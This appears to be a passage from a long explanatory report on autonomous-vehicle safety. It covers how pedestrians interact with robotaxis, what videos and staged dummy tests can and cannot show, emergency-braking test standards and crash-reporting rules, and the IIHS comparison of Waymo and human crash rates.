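A pedestrian usually gets no explanation and has to guess whether the car will stop. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball analysed this encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Millard-Ball argued that earlier work on driverless cars had ignored such strategic behaviour.

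The argument does not depend on exact numbers. Suppose crossing immediately is worth 1 to a pedestrian, a needless delay costs the car 1, and a collision costs each of them 1,000:

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian +1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

The pedestrian does better by stepping out if she expects the car to yield, and by waiting if she expects it to drive on. The car should yield if she steps out and drive on if she waits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and who gives way depends on what each side expects of the other.

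Let p be the chance that the car fails to yield. If the pedestrian gains 1 when the car yields and loses 1,000 when it doesn't, stepping out is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p to her, which is positive only when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This is the braking rule applied to the pedestrian's choice. If one human driver in 100 is too distracted, drunk or stubborn to stop, stepping out is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so she waits. If a robotaxi fails to yield only once in 100,000 times, stepping out is worth about +0.99, so she goes. The car then yields almost every time, because a collision is far worse than a delay.

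Maclean's reported that Volvo and Google had volunteered to accept liability for collisions involving their driverless vehicles, which gives them a strong incentive to build cars that avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists. Millard-Ball expected this to benefit pedestrians. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians could "act with impunity" and that cities might develop more neighbourhoods designed around walking. It also suggests that driverless cars would be slow in busy streets, which could put people off using them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

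The prediction depends on pedestrians recognizing a driverless car. Millard-Ball cautions, according to The Drive, that while such cars are rare, people may not know whether a human is driving and may wait to be sure. A robotaxi with visible roof sensors is easier to identify than one with hidden sensors. Pedestrians also have to leave the car enough room to stop. The model treats yielding as a choice, but the Waymo in Santa Monica was trying to stop and still hit the girl because she came into view too late.

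### Evidence from simulators and streets

The closest experimental evidence concerns drivers rather than pedestrians. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* describes two simulator experiments in which people drove through intersections as another vehicle approached. The researchers varied whether participants believed that the other vehicle had automatic emergency braking. Those who believed it did braked just as often but started later, relying more on the other car to prevent a collision. In the experiment with novice drivers, the delay appeared only where trust in the braking was higher.

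Drivers following a robotaxi may begin to take its brake lights less seriously if they often come on for no visible reason, as people do with an alarm that is often wrong. That would make the rear-end crashes described earlier more likely, but the simulator experiments did not test whether drivers react this way. There is even less evidence about cyclists, since *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* illustrated their reaction with a single participant.

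Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video of a man exploiting the caution of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. He hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of the car, then ran alongside it and appeared to try twice more, though he did not step into the street the last time. The Cybercab stopped each time. A Jeep got stuck behind it, and its driver changed lanes to pass.

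The man's behaviour fits the game of chicken only loosely. He was trying to provoke a reaction rather than cross the road, so his payoff was amusement or attention. The video also shows only one person on one street, and people don't film pedestrians who wait. A proper test of Millard-Ball's prediction would count how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets, then repeat the count as people get used to the robotaxis.

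In the Jeep incident, the man chose to take a risk that also fell on the driver behind, who had no say in it. An investor who posted the video worried that anyone could trap the passengers inside a car that always stops. A human taxi driver could try to get away from an attacker, but a car that stops for everyone in its path might have to wait for help.

### The case for more assertive driving

These problems give developers a reason to make their cars more assertive. A car could hold its speed for longer before slowing, edge forward at a crossing or accept a smaller gap in traffic. This could work without the car hitting anyone, because the pedestrian's choice depends on what she expects the car to do. With the payoffs above, she waits if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the car won't stop, even if the true chance is 0.001%.

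The bluff fails once people test it. The man in the video learned within seconds that the Cybercab would stop, and so did everyone who watched the clip. A car that always stops in the end can deter only people who don't know that, and a company could restore the threat only by letting its cars hit people.

A more assertive car also hesitates less, so it delays its passengers and other traffic less often. It may surprise the drivers behind it less too, if it doesn't stop for people who were going to wait anyway.

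The main safety objection to slowing later is that it leaves less time to correct a mistake. A car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph has to start braking about 42 metres away if it slows at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second squared, it can wait until it is 21 metres away, which is about 1.9 seconds later. An emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 9 metres. If the software fails to brake when it should, the car that brakes early has about 2.9 seconds to recover before even an emergency stop is too late, and the car that brakes late has about 1.1 seconds.

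Assertive driving also conflicts with the best way to handle uncertainty, which is to slow gently while collecting more evidence. Pedestrians take gentle slowing as a sign that the car will probably yield, which encourages them to cross. A developer who removes gentle slowing to discourage them also removes the car's safeguard against hitting someone it has not yet identified.

Assertive driving is also unfair to people who can't judge whether a car is bluffing, such as the two-year-old who was still crossing when the Fisher family's Waymo moved into the intersection. Pedestrians often have the right of way at a crosswalk, and a car that intimidates them into waiting takes that right away. Riders may object too, as the participant who wanted earlier braking at crosswalks did. The case for assertiveness is therefore stronger when a car is merging with other cars than when it is approaching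 people on foot.

### KitKat and public opinion

In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-loved neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. KQED reported that the death prompted an outcry and calls for stricter regulation, and that another Waymo struck a small unleashed dog a week later. In December, many Waymos blocked city streets during a mass power cut, and the company temporarily suspended its service.

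One cat's death is weak evidence of how often robotaxis kill cats. Waymo's fleet was driving roughly 14 million miles a month around that time. Suppose a resident considers it equally likely that the cars kill one cat per million miles or one per five million. At least one death in a month would be almost certain at the higher rate and about 94% likely at the lower one, so learning of a death should raise the resident's belief in the higher rate from 50% to only about 52%.

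A single case can still be informative if investigators can find out how the car went wrong, as they did after Elaine Herzberg's death. Without a similar record of what the software detected before the car hit KitKat, people can judge only the outcome.

How long an incident affects opinion probably depends on what people experience next. Ebinger and colleagues' participants regained their trust while watching the car drive normally. Someone who never takes a robotaxi doesn't have that experience, and hears about incidents but not the uneventful trips between them. Kaufman and colleagues cite research that found lost trust was hard to rebuild, and that a car's own mistakes did more harm than problems caused by other drivers or road conditions. Uber's and Cruise's programmes ended after crashes, which suggests that a few incidents can outweigh millions of ordinary miles, although both companies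 had also made serious mistakes beyond the crashes themselves.

Tech Brew cited survey evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers, so matching human safety may not be enough to win public trust. A higher standard is partly reasonable, because a fault in one car's software is usually present in the whole fleet. Billy Riggs told KQED, however, that the company can send a fix to every car and should not repeat an error. Waymo's cars continued to commit violations around school buses after its recall, which is a reason to doubt that this always works.

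Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), a simulator study, found that people's reported trust can differ from objective measures of it. Waymo's passenger numbers show that many people are willing to use its cars, but the numbers don't measure the views of people who choose not to ride, including pedestrians who distrust robotaxis and still have to share the street with them.

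## What videos and staged tests can show

A video of a robotaxi braking for a child is good evidence that the event happened, and a single video of a mistake can disprove a claim that a car never makes it. Videos are weak evidence of how often a car behaves a certain way, because viewers see only what somebody chose to film and publish.

### Clips from companies

Waymo posted a video on X in which two small dogs chase a ball into a street and children run after them. Parked vehicles hide much of the roadside. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street*, the car braked suddenly when it detected the first dog running out. The writer thought that a human driver might well have caused a tragedy, but conceded that nobody can know.

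The clip shows that a Waymo once detected a small animal among parked vehicles and stopped for it. Unlike most videos, it also includes the car's picture of the scene, with detailed outlines of the dogs and the people, so viewers can tell that the software had detected them.

A video of a car stopping well shows one stop out of many. Suppose one ride in 10,000 includes a hard stop for a child or an animal. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have 50 such stops to choose from. It would have 45 good clips a week if its cars handled 90% of them well, and 25 if they handled only half well. After the Santa Monica crash, however, Waymo published a written account, and Missy Cummings called on the company to release the video.

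A company can also shape a demonstration before anyone starts filming. In 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving from a house to an office car park. Viewers read on screen that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". *Self-Driving Deception* summarizes later reporting that engineers had specially mapped the route and that the car crashed at least once during filming. Reporters also found that Musk had told staff he would say the video showed future capabilities. When it came out, he instead tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all".

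The head of Tesla's Autopilot software later testified, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, that the company had staged part of the video and that it was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy at the time. Viewers could not have learned this from the footage. It came out years later through internal emails, court testimony and interviews.

### Clips from riders and owners

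In February 2026, a passenger in a driverless Tesla in Austin posted a video of the car swerving away from a Waymo that was turning onto the road. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that the Waymo appeared to cross the yellow lines. The passenger, an influencer who posts as Tsla Chan, claimed that the Tesla "detected it early" and that the couple in the car felt safer afterwards. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

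Viewers can see that the Tesla swerved and the Waymo took an odd path, but not whether the Tesla detected the Waymo early. A sharp swerve, like a hard stop, is if anything weak evidence of late detection. The cars also might not have collided without the swerve, because the Waymo might have stopped or corrected its path. Both cars' records would settle these questions, but neither company has much reason to publish them.

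Waymo had a full sensor record, so its clip of the children and dogs gives better evidence of what the software detected than the Austin clip, which a passenger filmed on a phone. But the Austin clip shows what looks like a mistake by a Waymo, which the company would have had no reason to publish. Riders also film failures by the cars they are in, as in the video of a Tesla robotaxi driving through plastic posts in Austin.

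Some people who film these cars do not feel free to publish failures, though. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) describes how James Locke, the founder of a Tesla owners' club and one of the first customers to receive Full Self-Driving, tweeted in August 2022 that the latest version still needed a lot of work. Musk replied that people should not ask for early releases "and then complain". Locke apologized and, two days later, called the software "amazing". Musk reasoned that early versions go to few cars because they have known faults. But if the people who get new software first expect a rebuke for criticizing it, their videos will make it look better than it is. Less than two weeks before this exchange, a Tesla lawyer had cited the experiences customers shared as evidence that the software was safe.

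Whoever publishes a clip, it usually leaves out several things that a viewer would need to judge the car:

- Failed attempts, which the person filming can simply delete.
- The car's speed. A hard stop takes about 6 metres from 20 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, and few viewers can judge speed from footage.
- The software version. A clip of last year's software is poor evidence about this year's, whether the car did well or badly.
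- Whether a person acted. A driver may have touched the brake, or a remote employee may have approved a manoeuvre.
- What the car detected. If a car brakes for a shadow just as a child steps out, the video looks the same as if it had braked for the child.

### Why one good run proves little

Suppose that a car avoids a dummy in 70% of runs. If someone films five runs, the chance of at least one success is over 99% (1 − 0.3⁵), and the chance of at least one failure is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A fan and a critic could therefore each film the same car and get a video that supports their view.

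A much worse car can also produce a good clip:

| Result of five runs | Car that avoids the dummy 70% of the time | Car that avoids it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 99.8% | 67% |
| At least one failure | 83% | 99.97% |
| Five successes | 17% | 0.03% |

Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is equally likely to show either car. If the clip shows a success picked from five runs, the viewer should be only 60% confident that it shows the better car. If the tester had promised to publish the first run whatever happened, a success would justify 78% confidence. Five successes out of five, with all the runs published, would justify more than 99%. The footage of a successful run could be identical in all three cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the tester chose what to publish.

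Testers can also determine the result without deleting any runs, by making the dummy appear so far ahead that any car could stop or so close that none could.

### Staged tests by enthusiasts and owners

In June 2026, David Moss, a tester, and a Tesla enthusiast who posts as ΛI DRIVR filmed a Tesla running version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) down a tree-lined street at 45 mph. Somebody threw a human-sized dummy into its path, and the car braked hard and swerved around it. Tesla's official account shared the footage as a demonstration of "superhuman reaction time", according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Avoided a Pedestrian Dummy at 45 mph*.

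Whether the reaction was superhuman depends on how far ahead the dummy landed, which Tesla North does not report. Suppose the car had to move 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared, which takes about 0.9 seconds. If the software responded in 0.2 seconds, the car needed about 22 metres in total. An attentive human who responded in 0.63 seconds, the shortest time in Waymo's formula for a vehicle braking ahead, would have needed about 31 metres. If the dummy landed between 22 and 31 metres ahead, the car avoided a dummy that such a driver would have hit. If it landed 50 metres ahead, a good driver would also have avoided it.

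When someone throws a dummy in front of a driverless car, a video could help show how quickly the car reacted, because anyone can count the frames between the dummy's first movement and the car's. But the software may have first detected the person throwing the dummy, who would not be there in a real emergency. Swerving is also only a good response if the space beside the car is empty. The test shows that the software steered around the dummy, but not what it would have done with a truck approaching in the next lane.

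Critics replied, correctly, that the system still needs a driver who is ready to take over. That matters for whether drivers should stop paying attention, but it doesn't contradict the claim about reaction time.

*Tesla owner puts FSD to the ultimate test by simulating pedestrians* (Fan, 2025) describes 14 tests published by another Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, with less flattering results. The car's display showed bright yellow "slow down" signs, but the car drove past them without braking, even when one stood in the middle of the road or beside a child-sized dummy. The car slowed or stopped in most cases when a dummy crossed 75 to 85 feet (23 to 26 metres) ahead. It did not stop in time when the dummy crossed within 15 feet, and Paul concluded, "There's just not enough time."

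Fan writes that the car had about a second to react at 15 feet, which implies a speed of only about 10 mph. At that speed, a car braking hard can stop in about 4.6 feet, so it should have had room to spare. At 20 mph, it would have had half a second, and no car could have stopped in time. Fan doesn't report the speed, so the cause could have been either the software or too short a distance to stop.

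The 14 tests are still more useful than a single clip because Paul varied the distance and published the failures. They give a rough idea of when the car fails. A child-sized figure beside a sign was a good reason to slow down, even if the sign had no legal force.

### Campaigners' tests

The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Full Self-Driving, has staged the best-known failures. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, is chief executive of Green Hills Software, which supplies software to carmakers.

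In June 2025, the group had a new Tesla Model Y drive past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out. A child-sized dummy then crossed in front of the car. *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that the car, travelling at about 20 mph, hit the dummy in all eight runs, though it eventually braked and stopped. The driver did not touch the pedals. After driving over one dummy, the car continued along its route.

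Eight failures out of eight are strong evidence that the car usually fails in that exact situation. If it could avoid the figure in a third of such runs, it would fail eight in a row only about 4% of the time. But commenters objected that a human could not have stopped either. A car at 20 mph needs about 7.5 metres to stop, including a 0.2-second delay before the brakes act. If the figure came out any closer, the test was impossible to pass, and the eight failures are not evidence that the car drives badly.

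Some also suggested that the software might tell a dummy from a real child, and one person posted a video of a Tesla stopping for a child. The video does not refute the test, since both can be genuine. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Phantom Braking & Pedestrian Safety Concerns Continue* raises the same possibility about the figure, which it describes as a cardboard cutout rather than a mannequin. A flat cutout seen edge-on is a poor imitation of a child. But this car did brake, which it would not normally do if it could safely ignore cutouts.

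The objections don't explain why the car drove past the bus. Drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, so a law-abiding driver would already have been stopped when the figure appeared. The car's failure to stop for the bus is a more convincing result than the collision because it happened in every run and doesn't depend on how realistic the figure was.

O'Dowd's business interest and long-running dispute with Musk are good reasons to ask for the full footage and the distances, but they are not evidence that the car stopped.

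An earlier Dawn Project video, released in August 2022, showed Teslas running over child-sized dummies. O'Dowd wrote that the cars would "indiscriminately mow down children", a claim that went far beyond what a few runs on a closed course could prove. According to Hetzner, the video had about a million views by late August. In a letter dated 11 August, Tesla's deputy general counsel demanded that the group take it down, arguing that the tests "misuse and misrepresent the capabilities of Tesla's technology" and ignored testing by independent agencies. O'Dowd refused to remove the video.

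Tesla's lawyers also relied on a claim by Electrek that Full Self-Driving was never on, because it needs map data that a closed course would not have. The Dawn Project answered with a sworn statement that the driver had activated it as the owner's manual instructs. Footage from outside the car could not settle whether the system was on, but a continuous recording of the car's screen, together with the car's data log, would have come much closer.

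Some Tesla fans tried to disprove the video by repeating the test with real children, and YouTube's moderators intervened. These tests were dangerous, and a car that stops for one child could still have almost any success rate.

### Tests that also penalize needless braking

All these staged tests put something in the road and check whether the car avoids it, so a car that braked at random every few seconds would do quite well. Official tests of automatic emergency braking therefore include situations where the car should not brake.

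The American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which applies to new cars and light trucks. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives over a steel plate 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes in roadworks. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a system that relies too much on radar may treat the plate as an obstacle.
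- The car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. A system that watches too wide a path may brake for them, as the simulated emergency brake described earlier did for cars parked along the kerb.

Testers do runs with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the peak deceleration. A hard stop would exceed that limit, but the mildest slowdowns that Tesla owners reported, which work out at about 0.15 g, would not.

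Passing these tests is weak evidence that a car will rarely brake needlessly in traffic. If a system brakes wrongly in 5% of test runs and testers run each of the four versions once, it has an 81% chance of passing all four. The standard also rules out testing in rain or fog, towards a low sun, or under bridges and overhead signs. Many Tesla owners blamed needless braking on sunshine and shadows, and the two fixed test layouts can't cover every shadow.

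The same standard sets demanding tests for missed obstacles. In one, a child mannequin walks out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. The parked cars are at least 2.2 metres to the side of the test car's centreline, so the mannequin is visible for about 1.6 seconds before it reaches the centre of the path. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time. A hard stop takes about 14 metres, which leaves the system about 0.6 seconds to detect the mannequin and start braking. Anyone can do this calculation to confirm that the test is possible. The Dawn Project's critics could have checked its test the same way if they had known the distance at which the figure appeared.

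Carmakers have resisted the standard since NHTSA adopted it in May 2024. That November, the agency granted parts of their petitions and corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The rule stayed largely unchanged, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The head of the industry's main lobby group predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The group sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold.

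On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving most manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking, a related problem because a system that brakes earlier at high speed has to act on weaker evidence. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and a danger to road users. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

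### Europe's answer to cars tuned for the test

Another weakness of a known test is that manufacturers can tune their cars to pass it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has found that good results in ideal conditions do not necessarily carry over to the road. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP's laboratories made small changes to standard tests. They added traffic cones beside the car's path, parked a car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. Some systems that scored well in the standard tests braked far less effectively in the modified ones.

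Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing* reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, presented the new protocols as a response to the problem. Since January 2026, testers have been able to change details such as the pedestrian's speed, starting position or direction. They pick one variation at random for each scenario, so manufacturers cannot prepare for just one layout. In the frontal-collision tests, however, only about 10% of the score depends on these variations, and another 10% on more extreme speeds and impact points. A car could therefore handle the variations badly and still do well overall.

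Euro NCAP also relies on manufacturers' data for many of the variations. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) lists ten variations of the test in which a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked vehicle. Testers can draw four of them at random for the track. Euro NCAP assesses the other six, which include bad weather and low sun, mainly from the manufacturer's data, although it can ask for a track test of two.

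Euro NCAP has also begun to judge driver assistance on public roads, partly because of complaints about intrusive interventions. The first of these assessments covers speed-limit alerts, over at least 2,000 kilometres in three or more countries. In What Car?'s *2026 car safety update*, Adriano Palao, who manages the work, calls phantom braking "one big issue" with adaptive cruise control. Palao plans to identify it by recording the road around the car with lidar, and to share the findings with manufacturers. The article gives no date for including phantom braking in the ratings.

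Driving on real roads would include the shadows and bridges that the American tests leave out, but the cars would have to be driven a long way. If a car brakes needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres on average, a 2,000-kilometre drive has only an 18% chance of including such an event. If it does so once every 1,000 kilometres, the chance is 86%. A 2,000-kilometre drive would identify the worst cars but could not separate the good from the fairly good.

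### Running each case three times

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of a complete automated driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, rather than emergency braking alone. The test took place in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers chose 14 driving skills and used recordings of human drivers to create cases of low, medium and high difficulty, based mostly on the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The software ran each case three times. It failed a case if it collided in any run, and it failed a skill if it failed any of that skill's cases.

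Autoware passed 6 of the 14. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
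| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |

The left turns show why repeating tests matters. Autoware crashed in about 7 of 273 runs, so someone who filmed five of them at random would have had an 88% chance of recording no crash. Repeating each case also catches software that behaves differently from one run to the next. If a car fails a case one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of exposing the failure, and three runs have a 49% chance.

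Even 150 runs at a crosswalk without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 2% in such cases, which would be disastrous for a fleet that meets thousands of pedestrians a day.

Liu and colleagues bypassed the software's perception and gave it the exact position of every object, so the collisions away from crosswalks must have come from how it predicted movements or responded to them, not from a failure to detect someone. Uber's software in 2018 had a similar flaw, because it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Bypassing perception also means the software probably passed more tests than it would have on the road, where a car would sometimes detect people late or not at all.

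The researchers also graded how cautiously the car behaved, so the assessment gives some evidence about needless caution as well as missed hazards. Autoware overreacted to vehicles cutting in during 81% of runs and usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared the crosswalk. It did not show the same caution toward people crossing elsewhere.

A second test put Autoware in simulated traffic for about 3,500 laps. The simulator made other drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do. After correcting for this, the crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware, a research platform, may not match commercial systems, so this is not an estimate for a Waymo.

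The laps also exposed needless stops that nobody had thought to test for. On a green light, the car stopped in an intersection for a vehicle approaching from the side, because its prediction software did not account for the other vehicle's red light. In a roundabout, a small intrusion by another car made Autoware replan its path and get stuck. The team reported that fault to the developers, who fixed it. A bystander's video of either stop would have shown the car braking for no visible reason.

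Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the physical track. A robotic platform moved a dummy child across the car's path in five cases, and another moved a dummy car across it in five more. The Tesla, which normally drove at 20 mph there, avoided a collision in all ten. The Dawn Project's car was travelling at about the same speed when it hit a child-sized figure in all eight runs.

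The two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers set the difficulty of each case by the deceleration it required and timed the platform to the car's measured position and speed, whereas the Dawn Project's distances are unclear. Five successes with the dummy child are also too few to establish a high success rate, because a car that avoided it only 70% of the time would have a 17% chance of avoiding it in all five tests. The researchers describe the track test as a demonstration of their method. Tesla had released version 14 by the time they published the results.

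## What crash reports and statistics can show

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week on public roads, far more than they could on any test track. Companies must report serious crashes to the federal government, even when the details are embarrassing. Together, the mileage and crash reports are much better evidence of how often driverless cars crash than videos are. But they are little help in judging needless braking, because most needless stops don't lead to a crash.

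### What companies must report

The record exists because of the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A company must report one if its automated driving system or driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious enough:

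| Result | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
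| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The last row includes a robotaxi that brakes hard for a shadow, jolts its passengers and drives on, and one that stops in a live lane while other drivers swerve around it. Companies must report a crash that their car's braking contributed to even if nothing touched the car, so the order covers the collision between the SUV and the pickup truck near the Golden Gate Bridge. If the SUV's driver had got past safely, as four others did, Waymo would not have had to report its car's stop. The rules for driver assistance leave out even more. If a Tesla brakes for no reason and the car behind dents its bumper, Tesla does not have to report it.

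Before the 2025 amendment, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed 736 crashes from that period. In exactly half of them, the automated car was stationary and the impact was too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Many of these would not appear in the record today. The change makes comparisons with human drivers easier, since people rarely report such bumps, but it removes some of the evidence of cars stopping unexpectedly. A fall in rear-end reports after June 2025 may therefore be due to the new reporting rule rather than better braking.

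NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary. It said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of minor bumps had rarely helped its investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses or mileage, because its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can still request such data once it opens an investigation, as it did when it investigated hard braking by Cruise cars.

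### California's rules on stops without a crash

California collects some of the information that NHTSA does not. Its Department of Motor Vehicles announced its latest rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and is phasing some of them in. Companies testing cars previously had to report disengagements, in which the automated system failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. They must now report mileage, system failures, immobilizations and braking events instead, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

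A braking event is a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). Only events on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more count. The company must report the location, the speed lost and the type of object the software was responding to. Investigators could compare the object type with video of the road to help identify false alarms.

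Companies have to report braking events only for cars under a testing permit. Waymo's public service runs under a deployment permit, so Waymo doesn't have to report hard stops with passengers on board. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all the companies testing there together drove about 9 million in the year to November 2025. The speed condition also excludes many of the streets where cars meet pedestrians. A hard stop at the spot where the Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica would not have to be reported under any permit, because the limit there was 25 mph.

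The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to report its braking events from the previous 12 months. The DMV can therefore examine the company's hard braking before its public service opens, but does not get regular reports of it afterward.

The rule on immobilizations covers both kinds of permit. A driverless car is immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue by itself, so somebody must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stuck, the speed limit, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. A stop like the one on the Miami on-ramp would count as an immobilization in California, but a two-minute freeze would not if the car then drove away by itself, even on a freeway.

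Ending disengagement reports may also remove some evidence of missed obstacles. Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. If the software works normally but misjudges a pedestrian, and the test driver brakes in time, the company may not have to report it. Disengagement counts were a crude measure, since nervous test drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, but they included some mistakes that a driver corrected before anyone was hurt.

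Police can now issue a notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and distance from objects in its path, which an investigator would need to judge a stop. The DMV can also restrict where a company operates without suspending its whole permit. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame before the ban in November. None of them crashed, so the DMV acted on behaviour that would not have appeared in the federal crash record. California will also penalize companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

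### How the IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

Most drivers don't tell the police about a scraped bumper, but until mid-2025 robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about every scrape. Comparing police totals with NHTSA totals would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. To deal with this, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports one by one.

The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or second reports of the same crash from another company, and removing these duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, and two more that had too little description to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors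 or famous name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the comparison with human drivers uses the 64 crashes in this group that involved a driverless Waymo. Excluding freeways, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same urban areas drove about 222 billion miles and had about 900,000 police-reported crashes.

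| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by humans' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Car hit the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit the back of the car | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
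| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

(The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles.)

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower. There were too few crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists to support a conclusion either way.

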